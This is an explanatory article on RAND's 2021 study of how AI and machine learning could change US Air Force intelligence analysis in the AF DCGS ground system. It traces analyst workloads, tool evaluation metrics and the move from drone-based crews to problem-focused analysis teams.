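# RAND's 2021 Report on Technology and the Future of Air Force Intelligence Analysis

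## The Air Force's intelligence ground system and the question put to RAND

In January 2021 the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit American research institute, published a two-volume study of how artificial intelligence, machine learning and automation could change the work of US Air Force intelligence analysts. Lance Menthe was its first author. The study covers one organization, the Air Force Distributed Common Ground System (AF DCGS), which is the network of sites, software and analysts that turns sensor data into intelligence for commanders.

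Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) is the military's term for collecting and using information from aircraft, satellites and other sensors. *Some ‘Quick Wins,’ But Air Force Struggles With AI* (Breaking Defense, 2021) describes AF DCGS as the Air Force's primary system for ISR, from collection through to delivery. The Air Force formally classes it as a weapon system, though a visitor would mostly see people at workstations. *AF DCGS*, by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), counts 27 networked sites in fiscal 2015, five of them core sites. They received data from the U-2 spy plane, from Global Hawk, Predator and Reaper drones, and from the MC-12, a small crewed aircraft. Active-duty airmen, reservists and Air National Guard members staff the sites, which trade tasks as weather, maintenance and technical faults change the day's flying.

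### One drone's video, from camera to report

The sites' core job is processing, exploitation and dissemination (PED). In *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation* (2012), Menthe and four colleagues at RAND defined processing as converting collected information into a usable form, exploitation as examining it and producing intelligence from it, and dissemination as delivering the result. They also described how a crew handled video from a Predator or Reaper. By then, such video took up more of the system's resources than any other kind of data.

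The work starts with a customer, usually the commander of a unit on the ground. A pilot and a sensor operator, typically sitting together at a base in the United States, fly the aircraft by satellite link and point its camera where the commander wants it. Airmen compare the camera's narrow view to looking through a soda straw. The camera shoots color video at 30 frames a second, and there is an infrared camera for use at night. The network carries the video to one of the ground sites, which planners have generally picked in advance through a PED tasking order.

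At the site, one imagery analyst watches the screen continuously. Another crew member, the tactical communicator, works the text chat rooms that connect the crew with the pilot, the sensor operator and the ground unit. If the analyst calls out a man digging beside a road, the communicator types it into the chat, and the unit can read it almost immediately. A supervisor oversees the exchange. A report editor then builds the written product from screenshots and text that the crew often pastes from the chat. The official standard called for seven people on a crew, but the larger sites usually managed with three or four.

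The live conversation is the main product here, and the written report is largely a record of it. Some of the tools were basic. On one visit, the RAND team saw an analyst give a report editor a sketch on a yellow sticky note to show which screenshots to use. In 2012, other agencies generally received only the finished reports, so their analysts could not easily go back to last week's footage to answer a new question.

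Commercial security firms have one person watch several screens, so RAND's 2012 team looked at whether Air Force analysts could do the same. The best evidence it found came from British experiments on prison surveillance in the early 1970s. Observers caught every suspicious incident when they watched one screen, 83 to 84 percent when they watched four or nine, and 64 percent or fewer when they watched sixteen. The team concluded that the Air Force was right to insist on one analyst per screen for video that someone must watch live and that troops depend on. This made it very hard to cut labor costs by reorganizing the analysts.

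### What a feed shows and what it means

Exploitation, in the narrow sense, means describing what one feed shows, as when an analyst annotates an image or turns a few hours of drone video into a storyboard of a vehicle's movements. Analysis means working out what many sources mean together. For example, an analyst might combine that vehicle's route with intercepted signals and older reports to judge whom the driver works for and where he will probably go next.

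*Leveraging the Past to Prepare for the Future of Air Force Intelligence Analysis* (Alkire, Tingstad and colleagues, 2016) ranks types of analysis by how much combining of information each requires. At the lowest level, an analyst interprets one set of sensor data, or several sets of the same type. At the intermediate levels, an analyst may correlate finished reports from different kinds of sensor, or fuse the underlying data so that signals and imagery together identify a target that neither could identify alone. The highest level is all-source analysis, in which someone with years of experience of a particular target uses all available information to infer intent or make a prediction.

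Practitioners disagree about where exploitation ends and analysis begins. Alkire and colleagues found it easiest to treat exploitation as a kind of analysis. They took their definition of analysis from the U.S. Air Force's *Revolutionizing AF Intelligence Analysis* (2014), a white paper that followed a 2013 meeting at which the service's intelligence leaders made better analysis and exploitation one of their five priorities. The paper describes analysis as "a cognitive activity—both art and science" that ultimately gives commanders an advantage in making decisions. The RAND team noted that some jobs in AF DCGS did not meet this definition.

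### More video than people

RAND's *Technology Innovation and the Future of Air Force Intelligence Analysis* (2021) describes the problem the Air Force brought to RAND. The amount of data is growing while the time available to use it shrinks, which makes it harder to get the right intelligence to the right people. Analysts have to exploit everything the sensors collect, so they are less able to take on higher-level questions. Their tools and databases do not help them reach the information they need.

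Most of the crews' excess workload came from the duty to exploit everything collected. The Air Force assigned PED crews by aircraft, with a fixed number of people for each round-the-clock patrol. Every additional camera therefore created work for a crew, even when there was little need for the footage.

In fiscal 2015, DOT&E found that video still froze or arrived degraded. An urgent problem report on the video software had been open since June 2014. Video analysts relied on software from outside AF DCGS that the Air Force did not plan to keep providing. Several sites had also set up their own teams to combine intelligence from different sources. DOT&E judged that these teams significantly improved the sites' understanding of events, but they were short of people, training and doctrine because the Air Force had given them no formal resources.

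How many people would it take to watch everything? The best-known answer comes from RAND's 2012 report. A single Predator or Reaper patrol could require up to 192 airmen, once planners allowed for shifts, leave and illness. Of those, 84 worked in PED, including 30 who exploited the video. Each aircraft supplied one narrow camera view, and there were fewer than 60 such views in all. But the Air Force was starting to deploy wide-area sensors. Gorgon Stare, the first of them, could supply ten or more views from one aircraft, and a planned successor called ARGUS could supply 65. Air Force projections put the total at nearly 4,000 views by 2015. If each view needed the usual 30 analysts, the arithmetic was

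3,900 views × 30 analysts = 117,000 analysts,

or about a third of the active-duty Air Force.

RAND's researchers called this a fictitious "scare number" and said that the crew sizes actually in use would roughly halve it. They presented it as proof that the Air Force could not staff the new sensors like the old ones. Lt. Gen. Larry James, then the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for ISR, used the number more bluntly. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Let the Machine do it*, he told a conference on March 23 that RAND had found the service would need more than 100,000 analysts by 2016, and said, "We have to let the machine do all that." The conference was almost certainly in 2012, since Air Force Magazine's *Will the Air Force Drown in Data?* (2012) dates the RAND report to March 6 of that year.

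Air & Space Forces Magazine also quoted James as saying that AF DCGS had roughly 6,000 analysts and would need over 100,000 by about 2015. By 2016, Alkire and colleagues had moved the date to the end of the decade and made the estimate conditional on the Air Force continuing to exploit video by hand. Although the estimate is a poor forecast of how many analysts would be hired, it is a good argument against giving every camera view its own crew.

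### Preparing for a different war

AF DCGS had developed around the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, where drones could circle for hours with little risk of attack, and the Air Force also doubted that its analysts were ready for other kinds of conflict. Lt. Gen. Robert Otto, by then the intelligence chief, commissioned the 2016 RAND study to find out whether they were. Nearly three-quarters of active-duty personnel had joined since September 2001, and many had little experience outside irregular warfare, such as counterterrorism and counterinsurgency. Libya had given an earlier sign of the problem in 2011, when the mission went quickly from evacuating civilians to enforcing a no-fly zone to protecting the population, and the intelligence agencies had not prepared enough information on targets in advance.

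Alkire, Menthe and colleagues surveyed Air Force intelligence personnel, interviewed specialists inside and outside the service, and reviewed earlier accounts of past operations. They formed hypotheses from part of this material and tested them against the rest. They also studied war games and planning scenarios to see what analysts would need to do in future campaigns. The survey was the weakest part, because only 54 of 250 people replied. The sponsor preferred that the team concentrate on what analysts needed to be able to do, so the study largely left aside how many analysts the Air Force needed and could not settle the argument over numbers.

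The scenarios suggested that wars might reach full combat within days or weeks, too fast for analysts to learn on the job as they had in Iraq. Analysts would have more data than they could handle, but little of the data that mattered most, from areas an enemy had closed to American aircraft. Automating the analysis of drone video would help them handle the volume but wouldn't supply the missing data.

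In Alkire and colleagues' summary, the team advised the Air Force to rewrite its doctrine to cover analysis for conventional war and to form a committee to decide which analysts were responsible for what. For training, the team recommended a professional development program that crossed the service's separate intelligence specialties, new courses on space and cyber intelligence, a more deliberate mentoring system, and exercises in which analysts could practice for wars unlike the recent ones.

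The recommendations on tools did the most to address the problem of exploiting all the data collected. Alkire and colleagues urged the Air Force to analyze data on demand instead of as it arrives. Software would label incoming data and store it in a shared cloud, with people helping until the software was good enough, and analysts would search the stored data when they had a question. The workload would then depend on what commanders wanted to know rather than on how much the sensors collected. The team favored software that helps analysts over software meant to replace them for data from a single kind of sensor. They wanted tools that analysts could adapt themselves for combining data from several kinds, because nobody could predict which combination the next crisis would require.

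There was reason to trust airmen to build their own tools. Senior Airman Zane Wright, an imagery analyst, had created UNICORN, a program for sharing intelligence with coalition forces in Afghanistan and Iraq. But RAND found that such tools usually stayed with the unit or circle of friends that made them, because the Air Force rarely supported their development and incompatible systems kept them from spreading.

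The Pentagon's 2018 National Defense Strategy made competition with major powers, especially China and Russia, its top priority. That same year, the Air Force's intelligence chief, Lt. Gen. VeraLinn "Dash" Jamieson, applied that shift to intelligence, surveillance, and reconnaissance (ISR) in *Next Generation ISR Dominance Flight Plan*. She wanted to replace a labor-intensive force built for uncontested skies with one in which people and machines worked together against an equal opponent. Publicly available information would become a foundation for warning and for directing sensors, which would free the most advanced aircraft and satellites for jobs that only they could do. The plan called for the force to produce more and better intelligence with fewer airmen by 2028. It contained only an initial assessment of how to get there, and much depended on software and data systems that the Air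 Force had not yet built.

### The 2021 study

Jamieson's office, the Air Force headquarters intelligence staff (AF/A2), asked RAND how new tools could help AF DCGS meet these demands and how AI and machine learning could fit into the analysts' work. Project AIR FORCE, the RAND division that serves as the Air Force's federally funded center for studies and analyses, took on the job. Such a center gives independent advice on questions its client chooses, and this question assumed that technology would be part of the answer.

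Menthe had worked on the video problem for years. He led RAND's 2012 report, which compared Air Force crews with security-camera operators and reality-television control rooms, and proposed organizing crews around an area on the ground instead of around each aircraft. He also co-authored *Motion Imagery Processing and Exploitation (MIPE)* (Cordova, Millard and colleagues, 2013), which recommended software that directs analysts to the significant frames.

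Both volumes of the new study came out on January 27, 2021. Volume 1 is 46 pages long and contains the findings and recommendations. Volume 2, *Technology Innovation and the Future of Air Force Intelligence Analysis* (Menthe, Goldfeld and colleagues, 2021), explains the study's methods, provides a primer on AI and machine learning, and presents case studies of analytic problems from earlier operations. It also states that the technology will not solve the Air Force's difficulties by itself. Volume 2 is 138 pages long in RAND's edition and has eleven authors, including Abbie Tingstad and Amado Cordova, who had also worked on the 2016 study.

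RAND assessed AF DCGS's existing tools and processes, surveyed the state of the art in AI and machine learning, and examined best practices for encouraging innovation and adopting new tools. AF DCGS had an uneven record in this last area. The Air Force declared the system fully operational in 2009, but six years later DOT&E still found its training inadequate and its requirements out of date.

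## What the report says AI can do, and the changes it recommends

In its summary of Volume 2, RAND says that the technologies it studied could help AF DCGS become more effective, more efficient, better at using human capital, and more agile. The summary does not define these aims, so the explanations here rely on their ordinary meanings. An effective system gives a commander intelligence that leads to a better decision. An efficient one produces the same intelligence with fewer hours or less money. Using human capital well means giving people work that needs their training, so that an analyst who has studied Chinese air defenses for ten years does not spend her shift pasting screenshots into a report. Agility is how quickly the sites can take on a new mission, sensor or piece of software, as they had to over Libya in 2011.

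A change can serve one of these aims without serving another. For example, the improvised teams that DOT&E praised for combining intelligence from different sources made their sites more effective but probably not more efficient, since they had no formal resources and presumably drew on people who already had other duties. Software that lets a crew write twice as many reports makes the crew more efficient but not more effective if commanders have no use for the extra reports.

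Output is also much easier to count than effect. In September 2015, Lt. Gen. Otto told a conference panel that the Air Force had used flight hours to measure the merit of its Predator and Reaper operations since 2001. Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted him as saying "Nobody can tell us that answer" about whether the flights were doing any good. A service that can't tell whether its flights do any good will struggle to show that a new tool has made it more effective, and will be tempted to count the hours of video the tool has processed instead.

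### Why AI alone would not be enough

RAND puts the study's central argument in a few sentences. Laid out in steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. Routine tasks take up so much of the analysts' time that they cannot do the larger strategic analyses that future threats call for.
2. AI and machine learning can take over some of those tasks.
3. The time saved improves intelligence only if analysts have the skills for larger questions and their commanders let them work on them.
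4. So AI and machine learning do not solve the problem alone.

The claim about routine tasks and the conclusion come almost directly from the Volume 2 summary, which also lists skills and training as a condition of success. The point about permission is based on what RAND wrote in the Volume 1 summary about the duty to exploit everything collected.

An invented example shows how much depends on that permission. Ten analysts on an eight-hour shift have 80 hours between them. They must get through 600 routine items, such as short video clips to annotate, at six minutes (0.1 hours) each. A new tool then halves the time per item, and some months later the amount of collection doubles. The hours left for larger questions are:

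- before the tool: 80 − (600 × 0.1) = 20 hours
- with the tool: 80 − (600 × 0.05) = 50 hours
- with the tool and twice the collection: 80 − (1,200 × 0.05) = 20 hours

The tool frees 30 hours, but the extra collection uses up all 30 because the analysts must still exploit everything. The tool does help them keep up, since the doubled collection would otherwise need 120 hours of routine work and the shift has only 80. But they have no more time for the larger questions than before.

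If the Air Force instead bought no software and dropped the rule, and commanders needed only half of the original 600 items, routine work would fall to 30 hours. The analysts would have 50 hours left, as many as they had with the tool. But somebody would have to know which half to skip. The on-demand analysis that Alkire and colleagues proposed in 2016 was one way to avoid this problem.

Extra hours also do little for an analyst who cannot use them. An essay in War on the Rocks, a website on defense and strategy, describes two signals analysts who disagreed about whether a jet bomber was training to use rockets or bombs. They went back to the signals repeatedly but could not find the answer, and a senior analyst eventually told them it was bombs. The essayist thinks the two relied on the one intelligence discipline they knew and lacked the context to understand their subject, and says such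 episodes happen repeatedly in Air Force intelligence. This is one person's anecdote, but it illustrates the skills premise well, since another 30 hours with the same signals would not have helped.

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, shared RAND's view in a March 2021 paper. *Ensuring Decision Advantage on the Future Battlefield* argues that AI may let intelligence agencies do their job in the shrinking time that commanders have to act, but that this would also take significant changes in human factors, not just technology.

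### What RAND recommended

RAND's public summaries of the two volumes show where the team thought the Air Force needed to change and why, but they do not list the individual recommendations.

In its discussion of technology, the Volume 1 summary emphasizes analysts' access to information as much as automation. A model that finds every truck in a week of video doesn't help an analyst much if the analyst can't search the results.

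On organization, Volume 2 discusses best practices for deploying new technology, because AI helps only if the Air Force implements it properly. AF DCGS had reason to worry about deployment because useful programs by its own airmen had tended to stay in the units that wrote them.

The summary of Volume 2 calls for analysts with "the right skills and training" to complement the software. The Air Force is still working out what that training should be. Air Force Times' *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (2026) covers a report recommending that officers earn a series of short certificates in AI and other advanced technologies, which the service would tailor to each career field. The scheme could later extend to enlisted and civilian personnel, according to the report. Starting with officers looks backward for AF DCGS, because enlisted airmen do much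 of the exploitation.

The condition that the Air Force implement AI "properly" makes the argument impossible to test unless someone defines proper implementation beforehand. Otherwise, a defender of the argument can blame any tool's failure on poor implementation. The Air Force therefore needed a way to tell whether a particular tool was helping.

### An early test on drone video

AF DCGS was already using some machine learning when the study came out. *Using AI to improve intelligence gathering*, an article by Patty Welsh of an Air Force public affairs office, describes a system called real-time analytics. The system is a platform that hosts algorithms, which engineers can add or replace without rebuilding everything around them. The users chose to try it on drone video first. Deep-learning models, which learn patterns from large numbers of examples, search the video for whatever a particular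 group of analysts needs to find.

The project began in 2016, when a commander at Air Combat Command wanted data analytics on both the old and the new versions of AF DCGS. That August a team started a three-month study, and in November it showed operators a sample of the technology. The project received funding in March 2017. The team installed version 1.1 in October 2019, then trained the users and validated the system by January 2020. On February 28, 2020, Will Roper, the Air Force's acquisition chief, announced that the system had reached initial operational capability, meaning a first version was ready for real use.

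Steven Wert, who ran the Air Force's digital programs, said the service was only starting to use machine learning to relieve airmen of "repetitive tasks," which is very close to RAND's premise about routine work. The team also tried to make the system agile by reviewing users' requests every three months, and it was considering audio and text chat as the next kinds of data. Even so, three and a half years passed between the first study and Roper's announcement.

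Welsh gives no figures for the time analysts saved, missed objects, or false alarms. A former analyst who managed the program said that it produced more timely and accurate intelligence, which is encouraging but isn't a measurement. Welsh also doesn't mention any change in the amount of video that crews had to exploit. The project is therefore decent evidence that the Air Force could get machine learning to its analysts, but it doesn't show whether anyone had more time for larger questions afterward.

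*Raven Sentry*, an Army War College article by one of the participants, describes an AI warning tool that began operating in Afghanistan in late 2020. Coalition forces were leaving and, without troops on the ground, could hardly maintain the network of human sources they had built over 18 years. The tool used large volumes of sensor data to help make up for that loss. The withdrawal in 2021 ended the experiment early. The author still thought it had shown what AI could do for military analysts, and he drew lessons from it about the organizational conditions that innovation needs. If he is right, besides freeing analysts from routine work, AI can find warnings in data that there are too few people to read.

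### Measuring whether a tool helps

Seven months after Menthe's study, RAND researchers Ish, Ettinger and Ferris published *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* (2021). It sorts AI systems into four roles: automating analysis, supporting collection, supporting evaluation, and prioritizing information. It then presents a simple mathematical model of prioritization, in which software directs analysts toward useful material and lets them pass over the rest. Such software would have to choose which half of the 600 items to skip.

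The model captures the consequences of the system's errors. Ish and his co-authors found that a system's effectiveness depends on both its own properties and how people use it. They also concluded that decisionmakers should pay close attention to the resources they devote to the mission beyond the cost of building the system. An accuracy score does not measure any of these factors.

Another example with invented numbers shows why. Of 1,000 video clips, 10 matter. A broad tool flags 100 clips, including 9 of the 10 that matter. A narrow tool flags 20, including 5 that matter. A useless tool flags none. Analysts first watch the flagged clips in random order, then use any remaining time to watch a random selection of the others.

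| Tool | Accuracy | Important clips found, on average, with time to watch 20 | With time to watch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 90.8% | 1.8 | 9 |
| Narrow | 98.0% | 5 | 5.4 |
| Useless | 99.0% | 0.2 | 1 |

The useless tool has the best accuracy score because it labels every clip unimportant, and nearly all of them are. Which of the other two is better depends on staffing. A site with time to review 20 clips should take the narrow tool, and a site with time for 100 should take the broad one, even though it is less accurate. A developer who has only the video and the models can't know which tool to deliver.

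Ish and colleagues therefore advise choosing the metrics before anyone builds the system, based on a detailed understanding of how analysts will use it and what its real impact would be. They also recommend checking and retuning the system regularly once it is in service, because the world it describes keeps changing. RAND's *Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* takes a similar approach to military planning. It offers a framework for judging whether an AI system suits a particular problem, and tests the framework on planning air attacks, managing sensors and rescuing personnel.

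A site has "properly" implemented a prioritization tool if it can tolerate the tool's errors with the staff it has.

### The case for a bigger change

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank on technology and security, thinks that intelligence agencies are preparing for too small a change. Its report *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) came out of workshops that it held with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) for intelligence and technology specialists in Washington and Canberra in November 2023 and February 2024. SCSP expects future AI systems to transform all of analysis. It disputes a view it found among analysts, that AI is "just another software tool" that agencies can adopt in the usual ways. It thinks managers should plan for what AI will be able to do in three to five years, not for what it can do today.

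RAND and SCSP both want people and machines to work together, and both want a better-trained workforce, but they differ on which work the machines will reach first. RAND argues that software will take over routine tasks and people will move up to larger questions. SCSP expects the earliest impact on all-source analysis, which Alkire and colleagues had placed at the top of their ranking, because all-source analysts work mainly with text, and language models can quickly read and draw meaning from large amounts of it. AF DCGS crews spend much of their time on video, so RAND and SCSP disagree partly because they are looking at different jobs.

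The workshop participants agreed that generative AI would not replace analysts for now. They thought the models they had could not match an expert's intuition for new connections between scattered facts. But they were judging the models of early 2024, and today's are far more capable.

Some intelligence practitioners at the workshops raised a concern that complicates RAND's argument. They said analysts become experts by sorting through incoming reports every day, including many that are only loosely relevant. From these, analysts learn how their subject fits together and sometimes spot a trend nobody was looking for. Software that showed them only the most relevant reports would take away that training. If the practitioners are right, routine work builds some of the expertise that analysts need for larger questions, perhaps including the senior analyst's knowledge of the bomber. Automating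 it could leave the next generation with more time for those questions but less ability to answer them. SCSP offers no data on this, and analysts probably learn less from annotating hours of footage of an empty road than from reading reports.

AI agents challenge the argument more directly. An agent is a system that is given a goal and chooses its own steps toward it. In 2024 SCSP imagined an analyst telling one to increase the data available on a foreign military site. The agent would work out what was missing, send requests to the units that manage satellites and signals collection, and draft cables to the embassy to guide human collectors. Agents now carry out long tasks with little supervision, especially in software. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on military uses of AI, notes that companies advertise language models to write briefings and draft reports for analysts. The premise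 that AI can take over some routine tasks is still true, but AI can now do more than those tasks.

Agents would also change how much analyst time it takes to exploit everything collected. In the example of the ten analysts, growth in collection uses up the time saved because every item still takes someone three minutes. If an agent handled the items alone, doubling collection would take no analyst time beyond what they spent checking its work. SCSP suggests that where nobody can fully explain an AI system's output, agencies might treat the system like a human source, judging it by its record and spot-checking a random sample. If the analysts rechecked one in ten of the 1,200 items at the original six minutes each, they would spend 12 hours and have 68 left. Spot checks would not be enough for live video that troops depend on, because a patrol needs to know immediately about a man digging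 beside the road.

The premise about skills holds up better, although the skills themselves change. An analyst who receives a finished draft from an AI agent has to judge whether it is right, possibly without having read the underlying material. SCSP's *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025) is more cautious here than the 2024 paper. It proposes an early phase in which analysts treat the output of several models as data points to compare, not as finished intelligence. RAND has also moved toward the work at the top of the ranking. *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025) examines what the Air Force will need over the next decade to combine information into an understanding of events.

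## How the report was received and what the Air Force did next

RAND's study seems to have attracted almost no public attention. No newspaper or defense magazine appears to have covered it, and there is no known review or public reply from the Air Force. Other researchers may have cited it, but nobody seems to have discussed it at length.

Some publications covered or quoted RAND's work on related subjects. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI Efforts Disorganized* (2019) covers a RAND study, ordered by Congress, of AI across the Defense Department. RAND found shortfalls in organization, planning, data, talent and testing. It mainly recommended strengthening the department's new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which had far more responsibility than authority. *The Future of War, Information, AI Systems and Intelligence Analysis*, on the technology and security website OODA Loop, quotes the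 evaluation study by Ish and colleagues. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RAND Corporation* page lists about a dozen stories going back to roughly December 2020, on subjects from training ranges to the defense of Taiwan, but none on Menthe's study.

The difference in attention is probably due largely to the reports' intended readers. Congress could act on the 2019 study in its next defense bill, so reporters had a reason to follow it. Menthe's team answered a question from one headquarters staff about one intelligence system, and that staff could use the answer without outsiders noticing.

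The Air Force may also have known the AI study's conclusions well before RAND published them in January 2021. In *Assessing the Value of Intelligence Collected by U.S. Air Force Airborne Intelligence*, Tingstad, Goldfeld and colleagues (2021) report that they first shared their work with the Air Force on September 13, 2017, more than three years before RAND published it. Five of that study's authors, including Menthe, also wrote Volume 2. The AI study may have gone through a similar process, so the lack of public reaction is weak evidence about whether anyone in the service used it.

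### Ten times the output

In March 2021, two months after the study came out, Jean-Charles Ledé, an adviser on autonomous systems to the commander of the Air Force Research Laboratory, told a conference about the results of using AI in AF DCGS. According to Breaking Defense, he said an AI system had "increased by a factor of 10 the data production from analysts" and that one cell of analysts with AI had produced more in three months than the rest of the Air Force did in a year. He may have meant real-time analytics, the drone-video system that entered service in 2020, but the article doesn't name the system.

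The two figures are hard to reconcile. To produce more in three months than the rest of the Air Force does in twelve, the cell had to work at more than four times the others' combined rate. If AI had made the cell ten times as productive, then before AI it was producing more than 40 percent as much as the rest of the Air Force (4 ÷ 10 = 0.4). That could be true if the cell specialized in something that few other units made. Or Ledé may have been counting different things in the two comparisons. The article has no definition of "data production", so it's impossible to tell.

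Ledé was much less satisfied with the Air Force's overall progress on AI. The service had put AI into a handful of systems for specific data-heavy jobs, but he said it had no way to get from "one-by-one, quick wins" to tools that everyone could use. RAND's 2016 team had seen the same problem on a smaller scale with programs that airmen wrote themselves.

He hoped for help from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, whose authority RAND had found inadequate in 2019. The center was offering a cloud platform where developers could access Defense Department data and build AI tools securely. AF DCGS was also a patchwork of data-processing programs, each specific to an aircraft, so a tool that worked with one might not work with another. On March 10 the Air Force gave Raytheon a five-year, $178 million contract to support the system's move to an open architecture, in which all parts follow common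 technical standards.

### From aircraft crews to problem teams

The Air Force was already changing how it organized its analysts. Brig. Gen. Gregory Gagnon, the director of intelligence at Air Combat Command, and Lt. Col. Nishawn Smagh explained why in an October 2019 article for Air Force Times. They wrote that as demand for intelligence grew after September 11, the service kept the same crew model and added more crews. It ended up with many more people, but the crews worked separately on similar tactical requests and had little sense of a larger purpose. They thought this suited counterterrorism but was a bad idea for a conflict with a major power.

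Air Combat Command was running a pilot project for Air Force commanders in Europe and the Pacific. The project gave mixed teams of airmen an operational problem to solve, whereas the old model assigned them a sensor to exploit. The command calls such teams analysis and exploitation teams (AETs). Carriere reports in *AF DCGS AET shift provides tailored analysis to Air Components* that AF DCGS began moving from PED crews to AETs in 2019 and completed the change in 2025.

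Carriere, a lieutenant at the command, describes how analysts used to work. An airman received an objective for the day, went to his assigned aircraft, and tried to give the customer an assessment from that aircraft's data. Lt. Col. Paul Stump, who helps oversee AF DCGS at the command, told her that an analyst might be staring at the answer in open sources, "but your job was to report on the MQ-9 data" (the MQ-9 is the Reaper drone). Airmen used to work independently, but in an AET they work together, start from the problem, and look for data from any source, including sensors in space.

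A commander in the Pacific might want to know whether a squadron of bombers has left its base. Under the old model, a Global Hawk crew might report that clouds hid the runway, while a U-2 crew reported on the hangars it had photographed. Both crews would have done their jobs, but the commander might still not know whether the bombers had left. An AET could start with last night's satellite pictures and online posts from people living near the base. It would need data from an aircraft only if those sources didn't answer the question.

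Live video that troops depend on still requires one analyst per screen, whatever kind of team the analyst belongs to. Carriere doesn't explain how AETs divide their time between live support and problems that take longer. This matters because a team with several people on live feeds has fewer left for other work.

### What to count

Carriere also explains why the command now thinks it misjudged its analysts' work. Under the PED model, it judged that work by the number of products analysts made, regardless of how useful they were as intelligence. Stump said that analysts would spend hours on products, expecting someone to review them and fit them into a larger picture, and often nobody did. The emphasis on production also left analysts with little follow-up contact with the commanders they supported.

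Ledé's tenfold increase in "data production" could be a large improvement or almost none, depending on what the analysts were producing and who used it afterward. An AI system that helps analysts write ten times as many reports adds little value if nobody reads them. But the term might have referred to other output, such as labels recording the time and place of every truck in the drone video. Those labels would be very useful to an AET looking for one particular truck, since it has to search data that other people collected.

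Tingstad and colleagues had worked on a better measure. Their project started as an attempt to find out what Predator and Reaper drones contributed to operations in the Middle East and Central Asia, which was close to the question that Lt. Gen. Otto said nobody could answer. After talking to people at several headquarters and at the 480th ISR Wing, which operates AF DCGS, the researchers decided that the problem went far beyond those two drones. Many Air Force organizations could not regularly assess their airborne ISR. Those that did tended to measure quantity, such as hours of surveillance, rather than quality or progress toward the mission's objectives. The team blamed databases not designed for the purpose, the lack of a common method, and how often analysts heard nothing back from the people who used their work, rather than the airmen's motivation or ability.

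The proposed method begins with a specific decision, such as whether to move a drone from one target to another. The assessor asks how relevant the information was to the person deciding, whether that person could use it to make the decision, and what resources it took to provide. The team tried the approach on simulated hunts for wanted individuals, varying the number of drones and the cloud cover. It recorded missed opportunities and the time it took to strike, among other results.

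A measure like this takes far more work than counting reports, and it depends on commanders taking the time to say whether a report helped them. It could also show whether AETs are better than PED crews, a comparison for which Carriere's article gives no figures. Both officers she quotes hold senior positions in the organizations that made the change, and she quotes none of the commanders who receive the intelligence. Her article is good evidence of what the Air Force changed and why its leaders wanted to, but much weaker evidence that commanders now get better answers.

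The move to AETs fits what RAND recommended about ways of working, but it doesn't show that the 2021 study had any influence, since the Air Force had started the move two years earlier. Gagnon and Smagh had also published a version of RAND's central argument, writing that using AI and machine learning for repetitive exploitation would let the service move many airmen to analysis and problem solving.

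RAND's older work is a more plausible influence. Menthe's team proposed organizing crews by area in 2012, and Tingstad's team told the Air Force in 2017 that it was measuring the wrong things. But Air Combat Command was doing its own research on assessment at the time, and its officers had years of experience with the old crews. RAND's researchers also learned about the system by interviewing the people who ran it, so some of the agreement may be because RAND wrote down what airmen already thought.

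### RAND's 2025 study of sense-making

In March 2025 RAND published a study by Warren, Menthe and colleagues on sense-making, the work of combining information into an understanding of events. The study covered the Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force, with a particular focus on how the department could combine different kinds of intelligence to find a target, fix its position and track it.

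Warren and colleagues mapped the department's sense-making process, identified its most serious difficulties, and assessed how AI could help with them. They then proposed a set of AI capabilities the department could choose from. They also compared ways of adopting AI and systematically analyzed the risks of one hypothetical system.

They found that the data needs as much care as the models. Someone has to build good datasets and attach the right metadata, such as when and where a sensor collected the data. This would support object-based production, in which agencies file what they know under its subject, such as a particular ship, rather than under the sensor that saw it. An AET needs a similar arrangement because it starts with a problem and doesn't know in advance which sensor will help.

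The team also thought that analysts could learn to anticipate an AI system's mistakes if they understood the limits of its training data. For example, an analyst who knows that a model was trained to recognize vehicles in desert footage should be suspicious when it reports none in a snowy forest. The researchers also saw a continuing role for expert systems, an older form of AI that applies rules written by people.

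Much of the advice concerns what could go wrong after the Air Force buys a tool:

- **Risk.** Every organization that does sense-making should assess the risks of an AI tool when it proposes the tool. The assessment should cover social, political and economic risks as well as technical and operational ones.
- **Tool fatigue.** Analysts get tired of learning new programs. ISR wings and air operations centers should therefore adopt fewer AI tools and prefer those that fit the way people already work, which would also reduce the need for training.
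- **Skill loss.** Analysts who rely on AI may become worse at sense-making themselves. The department's chief data and AI officer should have a plan to prevent this, which could include practice datasets that teach analysts to recognize useful information.

The 2021 study treated skilled people as a condition for getting any benefit from AI. The 2025 team, which studied a larger organization and harder work, worried that AI could erode those skills, as some practitioners at SCSP's workshops had feared. The team was also more worried than the 2021 researchers about giving analysts too many tools.

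The advice on tool fatigue is in tension with the idea that AI requires new ways of working. A tool that fits an existing workflow is easier to learn, but it also helps preserve that workflow. If AF DCGS had followed this advice strictly in 2018, it might have kept its PED crews and bought them excellent software. Warren and colleagues address this by recommending that the department start with AI that causes little disruption and use the experience to prepare for the disruptive AI they expect it to need later. That was sensible advice in March 2025, but AI has improved so quickly since then that the later stage may already have arrived. A department that is still choosing its first easy tools could be preparing for a stage its rivals have already reached.

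### Training and AI assistants in 2026

RAND returned to the question of skills in August 2026, in the report that proposed short certificates for officers. According to Air Force Times, RAND argued that the Air Force should treat AI as a matter of readiness, meaning how well prepared its forces are to fight. Units would have to keep up their AI skills all the time, since a single course early in an officer's career wouldn't be enough. The proposal also covers warrant officers, technical specialists that the Air Force recently brought back. They could earn certificates while doing their normal jobs, and the service would consider counting the certificates toward promotions and assignments.

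Hardly anyone had assessed how the kind of certificates RAND proposed work in military or government organizations, so the researchers recommended running pilot programs and checking the results before any large rollout. They also wanted the department to consider whether people had room for more technical training alongside their main duties.

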